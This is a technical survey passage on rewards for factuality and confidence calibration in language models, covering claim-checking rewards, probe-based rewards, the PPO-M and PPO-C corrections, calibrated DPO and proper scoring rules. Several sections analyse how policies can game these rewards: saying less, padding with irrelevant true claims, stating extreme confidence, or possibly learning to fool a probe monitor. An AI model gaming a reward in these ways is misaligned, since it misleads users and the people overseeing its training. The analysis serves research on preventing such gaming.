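Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, combined this check with DPO. Llama models with 7 billion parameters wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 questions about common medical conditions. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, and a small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking compared them with the subject's Wikipedia article. In each pair of answers to the same prompt, the one with higher precision was preferred. The biographies alone gave about 13,000 pairs. In earlier work, professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check a single biography.

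A second version did not use Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the base model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest matching group, so 16 matching answers out of 20 would give 0.8. This method relies on the pretrained model being fairly well calibrated. The score is closer to a reward for honesty than for truthfulness, because a misconception that the model repeats in all 20 answers scores 1.

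| Llama-2 version | Biographies: true / false claims | Precision | Medical: true / false claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model trained with ordinary RLHF | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| DPO, Wikipedia check | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, model's own consistency | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

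The Wikipedia version's share of false claims was 58% lower than the chat model's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. Part of that difference may come from the chat model's different training. When Tian and colleagues applied their method to the chat model, its share of false claims fell by about a third on biographies and an eighth on medical questions. Paid human checkers found that the accuracy of a Llama-1 model's biographies rose from 58% to 85%, so the gains were not just an artifact of the automatic checker.

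The source of the preferred answers also matters. In *FLAME* (2024), DPO made a model more factual when the pairs came from the model's own answers. When the preferred answers were written using retrieved documents, DPO made the model hallucinate even more than supervised fine-tuning did. Schulman's argument predicts this, because such answers can contain facts the model hasn't learned.

### How precision favours short answers

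Suppose answer A contains ten claims, nine of them true, and answer B contains three claims, all true. A reward based on precision, the fraction of claims that are true, would score A at 0.9 and B at 1.0, even though A gives the reader three times as many facts. It would also give 1.0 to an answer that stated one safe fact and politely avoided the rest of the question.

One fix is to add a detail term, $\lambda \log(1+F)$, where $F$ is the number of supported claims. With natural logarithms, the term is $2.30\lambda$ for A and $1.39\lambda$ for B, so A scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.11. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less to the reward than the one before.

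Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a detail term into a reward for online reinforcement learning at Meta. For an answer with $T$ claims in total, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats the original model's}]$$

and an answer in the wrong format gets −1. An automatic judge decides whether the new answer is better than one from the original model, mainly to keep answers relevant. The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also changes the ranking, because it has the same effect as adding one false claim to every answer.

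| Reward | A: 9 of 10 true | B: 3 of 3 true | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F/T$ | 0.900 | 1.000 | B |
| $F/T + 0.1\log(1+F)$ | 1.130 | 1.139 | B, narrowly |
| $F/T + 0.2\log(1+F)$ | 1.361 | 1.277 | A |
| $F/(T+1)$ | 0.818 | 0.750 | A |
| $F/(T+1) + 0.1\log(1+F)$ | 1.048 | 0.889 | A |

Under $F/T$, adding a claim that might be false lowers B's expected score. Under $F/(T+1)$, adding the claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true exceeds $F/(T+1)$, which is 75% for B. A detail term with $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers that threshold to about 67%. The extra 1 in the denominator hardly changes the score of an answer with 40 claims, so it discourages very short answers but does little to encourage very long ones.

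### What Meta's reward changed

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most precise answers. They then trained it with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, sampling four answers to each of about 4,000 synthetic prompts. They varied the terms of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of long-form questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

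| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
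| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model was rewarded for precision and relevance, with no explicit reward for detail. The share of unsupported claims fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, and the number of supported claims rose by 23%. Supervised fine-tuning had already raised precision to 55.9%, but with only 17.5 supported claims per answer. So reinforcement learning added the remaining 12 points of precision and all of the extra detail.

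Rewarding precision alone produced less relevant answers here, rather than short ones, and adding a reward for detail but not for relevance reduced relevance further. An answer can score high on precision and detail without answering the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

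The relevance term also explains much of the advantage over DPO. A DPO model trained on pairs chosen for precision reached 67.8% precision but won only 37.8% of comparisons. A model trained online on precision alone won 43.5%, so adding the relevance term accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between DPO and the final model.

### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a study separate from Meta's, scored each answer as a whole instead of counting its claims. A language model compares the answer with retrieved web passages and returns a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Training Qwen3-8B on this reward with GRPO reduced the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. A reward based on the share of supported claims reduced it to 40.6%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of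 answer quality, fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward and to 42.2 with the claim-share reward.

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were wrong. The reward alone doesn't guarantee this good outcome. A single wrong claim lowers the reward from 1 to 0, which favors answers with fewer claims. If every claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of being entirely correct, and one with three has an 86% chance. An answer without factual claims contradicts nothing, so it would earn 1. The KL penalty has to counter this incentive to say less. In one experiment, a coefficient of 0.001 let the model drift into brief, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented this.

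A stricter version of the reward did reduce the useful content of answers. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 only if a grader found no unsupported or contradictory sentence. In an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 51%, but claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6, and coverage of the points that a good answer should contain fell from 0.36 to 0.16. The stricter test may explain part of the contrast, since it fails true statements when the grader has no evidence for them. A test for contradictions passes those statements, but it also passes false ones that no retrieved page addresses.

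Adding a logarithmic detail term and a relevance term hardly helped this model, which still made only 8.9 claims per answer. Wang and colleagues had more success with checklists, written by other language models, of the points that an answer to each question should cover. Rewarding coverage alone raised it to 0.53 but reduced the share of fully supported answers to 15%. Rewarding a weighted sum of support (0.5), coverage (0.4) and relevance (0.1) gave 38% fully supported answers and coverage of 0.46, both well above the original model's results. Unlike a count of true facts, the checklist directs the extra detail toward the question.

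A checklist can still push a model to discuss things it doesn't know. To limit this, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built a checklist from facts the model could already state. They sampled eight answers from the base model for each question and kept the important claims that Wikipedia supported. The reward increases when an answer covers those facts, and a small model trained on the same checks scores the answer's claims for truth. All the searching happens before reinforcement learning starts, so training also takes fewer resources.

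### The model's own features as the fact signal

The time and hardware needed to check claims are a serious obstacle to doing so during training. The original version of VeriScore, the checker on which Meta based its reward, took about two minutes per answer. Meta cut this to under five seconds, but the checker used 32 high-end GPUs in addition to the 40 that trained and ran the policy.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of this work with probes of the model's internal activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro first used web search to label claims written by Gemma-3-12B. One probe learned to locate factual claims in Gemma's text, and another learned to predict which of them Gemini would label false. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy opens a side conversation in which it maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. Two further probes score the retractions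 and corrections. The reward is that score multiplied by automatic ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those points came from the trained model making fewer errors in its ordinary writing, while 35 came from the model writing more carefully after corrections were inserted into its answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the original model already reduced hallucinations by about 31%. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so the 10-point gain did not come from saying less. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini with search.

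These probes learned to predict Gemini's verdicts. They may not measure what the model believes, because a feature can predict an error without representing it as one. They still show that the activations hold information that the model does not put into words. When Gemma rated its own corrections in text, choosing the best of 256 by those ratings worked almost 15 points less well than choosing by the probes.

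Training against a probe could also teach a model to fool it. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which was given the policy's text, so the policy could influence the score only through what it wrote. They saw no sign of evasion in 360 training steps, but say it might appear with longer training.

### Replications and checker errors

Later tests of these rewards have been less encouraging. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained several models with the claim-share and all-or-nothing rewards and scored them on precision and detail together. Llama-3.1-8B improved by more than 6 points with either reward, but Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters changed by less than 1 point. Because the score counts detail, a model that becomes more precise by saying less may not improve on it.

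In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods, including *FLAME* and Meta's, but could not fully reproduce the results of any of them. With Meta's reward, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. That run used a tenth of the original training and updated only a small set of added weights, so it is weak evidence against the published result. When they ran the methods through the same test on Llama-3.1-8B, none gave a substantial improvement.

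They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with Meta's reward, and showed that the reward rises with the number of such claims. The reward therefore encourages padding, but the comparison doesn't show that training increased it, because this model was at the low end of the 36% to 46% range among methods that gave long answers.

In their audit of VeriScore, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Training on its verdicts would therefore penalize many claims that the evidence supports. A true claim also fails when the search finds nothing about it, so a model can raise its score by keeping to well-documented facts. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20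 points for the methods that gave long answers.

*FARCA* (2026) tries to limit the damage from unreliable verdicts by estimating how far each verdict depends on the most relevant evidence and giving the unreliable ones less weight. It also scores claims separately. A single high reward for all of answer A would make the model more likely to repeat its one false claim along with the nine true ones.

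### Supported claims and confidence

Even if the checker made no mistakes, the reward would not depend on how confidently an answer states each claim. As with short answers, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-known fact, and answer A gets no extra penalty for stating its false claim as firmly as its true ones.

Some researchers have therefore had models rate their confidence in parts of a long answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model score its confidence in each claim and removes the low-scoring claims before producing the final text. Luo and colleagues used supervised training to make a model label its reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable and build its answer from the reliable ones. This raised Qwen3-8B's combined score from 65.6 to 69.1, a larger gain than either reward had produced.

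*LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give each sentence a confidence score that agrees with a separate fact check. The reward penalizes false statements only when the model gives them high confidence, so a model could score well with a page of falsehoods if it marked each one as doubtful.

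## Correcting reward models that favour confident answers, 2024

Unlike most fact-checking rewards, reward models trained on human preferences respond to confidence, but they tend to score more confident answers higher even when the answers are poor. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this bias and proposed two corrections. Both get all their information about which answers are good from preference data, without an answer key.

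### Identical answers with different scores

For the diagnostic test, Leng and colleagues used RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then appended a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each answer. In two of the comparisons, the reward model scored two copies of the same answer that differed only in this number. The results below are for ArmoRM, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters.

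| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen or rejected answer, no scores | 2,737 | 231 |
| Same chosen answer, high or low score | 2,884 | 89 |
| Same rejected answer, high or low score | 2,598 | 374 |
| Chosen answer with low score, or rejected answer with high score | 1,198 | 1,754 |

Preferring a high score on a chosen answer is reasonable, since a good answer deserves confidence. The third row shows the bias, with ArmoRM preferring the high score on 87% of the rejected answers. The last row shows that adding one line to each answer reduced the share of pairs that ArmoRM ranked correctly from 92% to 41%.

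All 15 reward models that Leng and colleagues tested this way preferred high confidence scores on rejected answers, in 55% to 94% of cases. The bias was weaker without the instruction explaining what the score means. Without it, ArmoRM preferred the high score on only 53% of rejected answers, and one model, StableLM 2 12B Chat, preferred the low score about 60% of the time on both chosen and rejected answers. The test also somewhat overstates the error, because a rejected answer may be correct but worse than the chosen one.

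### From a biased reward to an overconfident policy

Leng and colleagues suggest that this bias explains why models become more overconfident after RLHF. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, two open models gave a wide range of confidence scores before preference training and mostly high ones afterwards. But ordinary RLHF prompts seldom ask for a numerical confidence score, so the reward model has few chances to reward a high one. The paper's baseline PPO run included no prompts that asked for a score.

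A second PPO run, which tests the explanation more directly, used the same reward model but added the confidence instruction to 25% of the single-turn prompts. When the resulting Llama3-8B had to answer the school maths questions in GSM8K without writing out any reasoning, its accuracy was 0.1046, its ECE was 0.8954 and its AUROC was 0.5. If a model is overconfident at every level, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence. Here they add up to exactly 1, as they would if the model wrote 10 beside every answer. On the other five test sets, the sum was at least 0.98.

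Training with the biased reward model makes the policy extremely overconfident when it has to state a confidence score during training. Models that never had to state a score are also overconfident, which needs another explanation, possibly a preference for confident wording that carries over to numbers.

### PPO-M: retraining the reward model

The first correction, PPO-M, fine-tunes an existing reward model before PPO starts. Leng and colleagues took about 2,500 pairs from each of 12 open preference datasets and made two versions of both the chosen and the rejected answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. Where the datasets included quality ratings, they kept only pairs whose ratings differed by a large amount. In one maths dataset, answers with similar ratings often reached the same solution, so training on those pairs would have taught the reward model to prefer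 low confidence in a correct answer.

Writing $R$ for the reward model's score, $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R(y_w, \text{high}) - R(y_w, \text{low})\big) + \log \sigma\big(R(y_l, \text{low}) - R(y_l, \text{high})\big)\Big]$$

The first term of the loss trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the chosen answer, and the second trains it to prefer low confidence on the rejected one. Neither term compares the two answers, so the loss relies on the reward model's existing ability to tell them apart. Fine-tuning largely preserved this ability. The Llama reward model preferred the chosen answer in 2,460 pairs before fine-tuning and 2,442 afterwards.

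Fine-tuning removed most of the bias. The reward model favoured the high score on 97% of chosen answers and 94% of rejected ones before fine-tuning, and on 64% and 38% afterwards. Across both kinds of answer, it favoured the appropriate score 63% of the time, up from 52%. This is still a weak signal, probably because the reward model is given one answer at a time, which often isn't enough to determine whether people preferred another.

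Even a perfect fit to this loss would not reward calibrated scores. Suppose that answers of a certain kind are the chosen ones with probability $p$. The loss is then smallest when

$$R(y, \text{high}) - R(y, \text{low}) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For $p = 0.6$ the gap is 0.41, and for $p = 0.9$ it is 2.20. In both cases the policy gets more reward for a high score than for a low one. The loss does not make 6 the best score for an answer with a 60% chance of being good. If the training scores came from the same ranges as in the diagnostic test, the reward model was never trained on a score between 4 and 6.

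### PPO-C: adjusting the reward during training

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. During PPO, a program removes the confidence score from the policy's answer, and the reward model scores what remains. Call this score $\hat r$. The program also keeps a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores, with a weight of 0.1 on the newest batch. If the policy stated confidence $c$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is

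$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(c - 0.5), \qquad w = 2$$

An answer that scores above the running average counts as good, so high confidence increases its reward. For an answer below the average, high confidence reduces the reward. Suppose the running average is 0.8:

| Score of the answer | Reward at confidence 0.9 | Reward at confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 + 2(0.4)(0.4) = 1.52 | 1.2 + 2(0.4)(−0.4) = 0.88 |
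| 0.4 | 0.4 + 2(−0.4)(0.4) = 0.08 | 0.4 + 2(−0.4)(−0.4) = 0.72 |

With $w = 2$ the formula simplifies to

$$r = \bar r + 2c\,(\hat r - \bar r)$$

so confidence works like the stake in a bet that the answer will score above average. At full confidence, the gap between the answer's score and the average counts double. At zero confidence, the reward equals the running average however good or bad the answer is, and the policy gains nothing by improving it. That may be one reason for a trade-off that Leng and colleagues found when they varied $w$. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 reduced Llama3-8B's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046, but its score on Arena-Hard, an automatic test made of 500 technical requests, fell from 14.7 to 13.7.

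### Results on six datasets

Leng and colleagues tested both methods on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, starting from versions trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but not RLHF. The table gives the ECE when the models answered without reasoning first. Professional Knowledge combines four subjects from MMLU, and the TruthfulQA questions are multiple-choice.

| Dataset | Llama: SFT | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C | Mistral: SFT | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
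|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Object Counting | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
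| Professional Knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average ECE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Average AUROC | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Both corrections gave a lower ECE than ordinary PPO on every dataset. Accuracy stayed close to PPO's in most cases. On CommonsenseQA, for example, Llama3-8B was right 76% of the time after ordinary PPO and 77% after either correction.

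The paper's claim that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse does not hold for Llama3-8B. PPO lowered its ECE on four of the six datasets when the model answered directly and on five of six when it reasoned first. Higher accuracy explains the largest of these improvements. On GSM8K with reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26, while average confidence stayed near 100%. For Mistral-7B, ordinary PPO raised the ECE on five of the six datasets with direct answers, though by less than 0.02 each time.

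The last row of the table shows the more serious problem. An AUROC of about 0.55 is only slightly better than chance, and neither correction improved it. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C reduced Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.43 to 0.35, but the AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.49. When the models reasoned before answering, each correction raised Mistral-7B's average AUROC from 0.56 with ordinary PPO to 0.60, but Llama3-8B's stayed between 0.57 and 0.58.

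Most of the gain in ECE therefore came from lower confidence overall, not from a better sense of which answers were right. The probabilities Llama3-8B gave to each score on TruthfulQA fit this account, since it favoured 10 after ordinary PPO and 9 after PPO-M. If a model that is overconfident on every answer gives each one a 9 instead of a 10, its ECE falls by 0.10 even though the scores are no more informative.

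The models also remained badly overconfident on hard questions. On GSM8K without reasoning, they answered about 10% correctly, and neither method brought their ECE below 0.80.

The corrections did little harm to the models' conversational ability. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 multi-turn questions, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. Its Arena-Hard scores were 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7 respectively. Mistral-7B's MT-Bench scores rose slightly with both methods. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 10.5 to 9.9 with PPO-M and rose to 11.4 with PPO-C.

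### Why PPO-C rewards extreme scores

PPO-C's reward is linear in the stated confidence, which creates a problem that would remain with unlimited training and a perfect reward model. When the policy states its confidence, it doesn't know exactly how the reward model will score the answer. Its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \bar r + 2c\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat r] - \bar r\big)$$

This is a straight line in $c$, so its highest point is always at one end. The best confidence is 1 if the policy's expected score is above average and 0 if it is below average.

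Suppose the average is 0.8, as before, and an answer has a 60% chance of scoring 1.2 and a 40% chance of scoring 0.4. Its expected score is 0.88. Stating 60% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.896, but stating 100% gives 0.96. If the chances are reversed, the expected score is 0.72, and stating 40% confidence gives 0.736 while stating 0% gives 0.8. A policy that maximized this reward would state 100% confidence in answers that are good 60% of the time and 0% in answers that are good 40% of the time, for an ECE of 0.4. Under a proper scoring rule, stating 60% and 40% would give the highest expected reward.

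This seems to conflict with the results, in which PPO-C had the lowest ECE on most of the Llama datasets. A likely explanation is that training stopped far from the optimum. Training was a single pass over 20,480 prompts, only some of which asked for a score, and a KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point. The running average also helps, because if the policy cannot predict which of its answers will score above average, the expected gap $\mathbb{E}[\hat r] - \bar r$ is close to zero and its confidence hardly affects the reward.

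In one ablation, Leng and colleagues removed that protection by fixing $\bar r$ at its initial value instead of updating it. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B's accuracy and ECE then added up to 1 with an AUROC of 0.50, and on the other datasets they added up to at least 0.98. So the policy gave almost every answer a confidence of 10, as it had with the biased reward model. Presumably, PPO had raised the policy's reward scores above the old average, so nearly every answer counted as good and full confidence earned the most reward.

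PPO-C also compares an answer's score with an average across different prompts, but the pairwise loss does not determine the general level of scores for each prompt. If the reward model happens to give high scores to every answer about cooking and low scores to every answer about tax law, PPO-C will teach the policy to be confident about cooking, whether or not its answers are correct.

Combining the two corrections didn't help. Llama3-8B's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.18 with both, about the same as with ordinary PPO. Leng and colleagues suggest this is because the retrained reward model had learned to rate answers that include a confidence score, and PPO-C removes that score.

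### Calibrated DPO

The PPO-M loss also works without a separate reward model. Leng and colleagues put DPO's substitute for the reward, $h_\theta(y)$, in place of $R$ in the confidence loss and added the result to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}$$

They applied this loss to models that had already gone through DPO. Because it involves new preference data, they also trained a control on the same data with the ordinary DPO loss. These are averages over the six datasets when the models reasoned first:

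| Model | ECE | AUROC | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original DPO | 0.33 | 0.56 | 13.4 |
| Mistral-7B, more ordinary DPO | 0.24 | 0.61 | 14.3 |
| Mistral-7B, calibrated DPO | 0.18 | 0.66 | 15.9 |
| Llama3-8B, original DPO | 0.35 | 0.58 | 15.9 |
| Llama3-8B, more ordinary DPO | 0.35 | 0.58 | 15.2 |
| Llama3-8B, calibrated DPO | 0.26 | 0.63 | 14.7 |

AUROC improved by about 0.05 over the control for both models, so the confidence scores became somewhat more informative as well as lower. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72. More than half of Mistral-7B's improvement in ECE came from the extra preference data alone. For Llama3-8B, the extra data made no difference to the averages, and the whole improvement came from the confidence loss.

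It isn't clear why DPO did better than PPO here. It may be because PPO-M trains the policy through a reward model that prefers the appropriate score only 63% of the time, while calibrated DPO trains the policy directly on which answers people chose.

### A later test on TriviaQA

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) included PPO-M and PPO-C among the baselines for its own method, which sets the reward by scoring the model's stated confidence against an answer key with a proper scoring rule. The test used trivia questions, and the untrained model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

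| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.33 | 0.53 | 57.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.36 | 0.54 | 52.6% |

On these figures, neither correction improved calibration much. Adding the ECE to the accuracy suggests that average confidence was about 98% for the untrained model, 90% for PPO-M and 89% for PPO-C. Both corrected models were less confident, as intended, but they were also less accurate, so the gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed. Leng and colleagues, who started from a different version of Llama 3, found no comparable loss of accuracy, so the drop may reflect the choice of model more than the two rewards.

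Lower accuracy is a less convincing explanation for the AUROC, which was below that of the untrained model in both cases. A probe that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained with the answer key reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the same questions, so the model did contain usable information about its own errors. PPO-M and PPO-C did not bring that information into the stated scores, at least on this test.

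### Other designs from 2024

Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When to Trust LLMs*, tried a method close to PPO-M about six months before PPO-M appeared. They attached a confidence of 0.9 or 0.1 to answers from a preference dataset, trained a reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones, and used that model for PPO. Llama 2's ECE fell, but so did its accuracy. When the reward is for matching confidence to quality, a model can earn it by giving a bad answer with low confidence, which is easier than writing a good answer. PPO-M was less exposed to this shortcut because its reward model had first learned to rank the answers themselves.

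Tao and colleagues then separated the two goals. A quality reward model gives each answer $i$ in a batch a score $Q_i$, and a second term compares answers in pairs:

$$r_i = Q_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} (c_i - c_j)(Q_i - Q_j)$$

The term is positive when the better of two answers also has the higher confidence. For a batch of $n$ answers with average quality $\bar Q$, raising $c_i$ changes the sum at a rate of $n(Q_i - \bar Q)$. This is the same incentive as in PPO-C, with the batch average in place of the running average. Both are linear in $c_i$, so the best confidence to report is 0 or 1, and both compare scores across different prompts.

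Mistral 7B's ECE on TruthfulQA nevertheless fell from 0.338 to 0.023, while its accuracy stayed at about 33%. But the correlation between its confidence and the correctness of its answers was only 0.15, up from 0.01. A model with that accuracy can reach such a low ECE by stating about 33% confidence most of the time. Llama 2 13B's ECE fell much less, from 0.589 to 0.494.

The other designs used information about which answers were correct. In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) sampled several chains of reasoning for each question and summarized the inconsistencies among them. They used supervised training on these summaries to teach the model to explain its uncertainty in words. They then used PPO to reward high confidence in correct answers and penalize it in wrong ones. *SaySelf* reduced calibration error while maintaining task performance, and the explanations contributed to the calibration.

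*LACIE* (2024) targets how confident an answer sounds. A speaker model writes a long response that expresses its confidence in words, and a listener model decides whether to accept the answer. The listener is told to ignore what it knows about the subject but does this poorly, so the training procedure also hides the answer itself, and the listener has to judge by the phrasing. The preference pairs for DPO favour correct answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it doesn't. The worst outcome is a wrong answer that the listener accepts, which is the error that Wen and colleagues saw increase in human evaluators after RLHF. On TriviaQA, *LACIE* reached an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.72. These figures are much better than the later ones for PPO-M and PPO-C, but they come from a different experiment, and *LACIE* had the advantage of an answer key.

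*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band et al., 2024) also bases the reward on how the text affects its audience. A reader uses the model's text to make probability forecasts about related questions, and the model is trained with PPO using a reward based on how good those forecasts are. A confident falsehood lowers the reward because it misleads the reader. Needless hedging also lowers it because it leaves the reader less certain than the facts allow. This reward can apply to a long text in which some claims deserve more confidence than others, unlike a score written beside a single answer.

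## Scoring rules as rewards for stated confidence, 2025 to 2026

PPO-C's reward was linear in the stated confidence, so the best confidence to state was always 0% or 100%. In 2025, researchers replaced the linear term with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected reward for stating the true probability. Computing the score requires knowing whether each answer was correct, so these methods mostly use an answer key or a real-world outcome instead of human preferences.

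### Why the error has to be squared

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being correct and the model states confidence $q$. The simplest penalty is the distance between $q$ and the outcome, 1 or 0. Its expected value is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + (1-2p)\,q$$

This is linear in $q$, like PPO-C's reward, so it is lowest at $q = 1$ if $p$ is above one half and at $q = 0$ if $p$ is below it. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so a model trained with this penalty would learn to exaggerate.

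Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, whose expected value, $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, is smallest at $q = p$. For the same answer, the expected penalty is now 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

Raising the stated confidence $q$ lowers the penalty if the answer is right and raises it if the answer is wrong. With absolute error, these two changes are the same size at every $q$, so the expected penalty is lowest when $q$ is at the extreme that matches the more likely outcome. With squared error, the reduction shrinks and the increase grows as $q$ rises, and their expected values balance at $q = p$.

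The log score is also proper. It gives a reward of $\ln q$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The derivative of its expected value, $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = p$. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong answer at 99% confidence is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score, and at 100% the log penalty is infinite.

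### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni et al.) used the log score as the reward. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered a trivia question, then stated its confidence from 0 to 10. A program checked the answer against the key, and PPO updated the model on the confidence tokens alone, treating the answer as fixed text.

To avoid infinite penalties, the program limited confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999. It also rescaled the reward linearly to run from −1 to 1, which doesn't change the best confidence to state. The coarse scale does change it, because with no option between 9 and 10, stating 10 is best only for answers with at least a 98% chance of being correct.

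| Method on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated confidence | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63.1% |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.32 | 0.78 | 59.6% |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.11 | 0.82 | 62.2% |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.02 | 0.82 | 59.3% |
| Log-score reward, stated confidence | 0.02 | 0.86 | 63.1% |

The log-score reward made the model's stated scores on these questions reflect its internal information about its errors, which PPO-M and PPO-C had failed to do. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probe did. Stating a score takes only a few extra tokens per answer, whereas measuring agreement requires ten full answers.

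The method also worked on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, though less evenly. ECE fell to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B but only to between 0.09 and 0.15 for two Qwen models and a Gemma model. The probe had a lower ECE than the trained model on all four, but the trained model had a higher AUROC on three.

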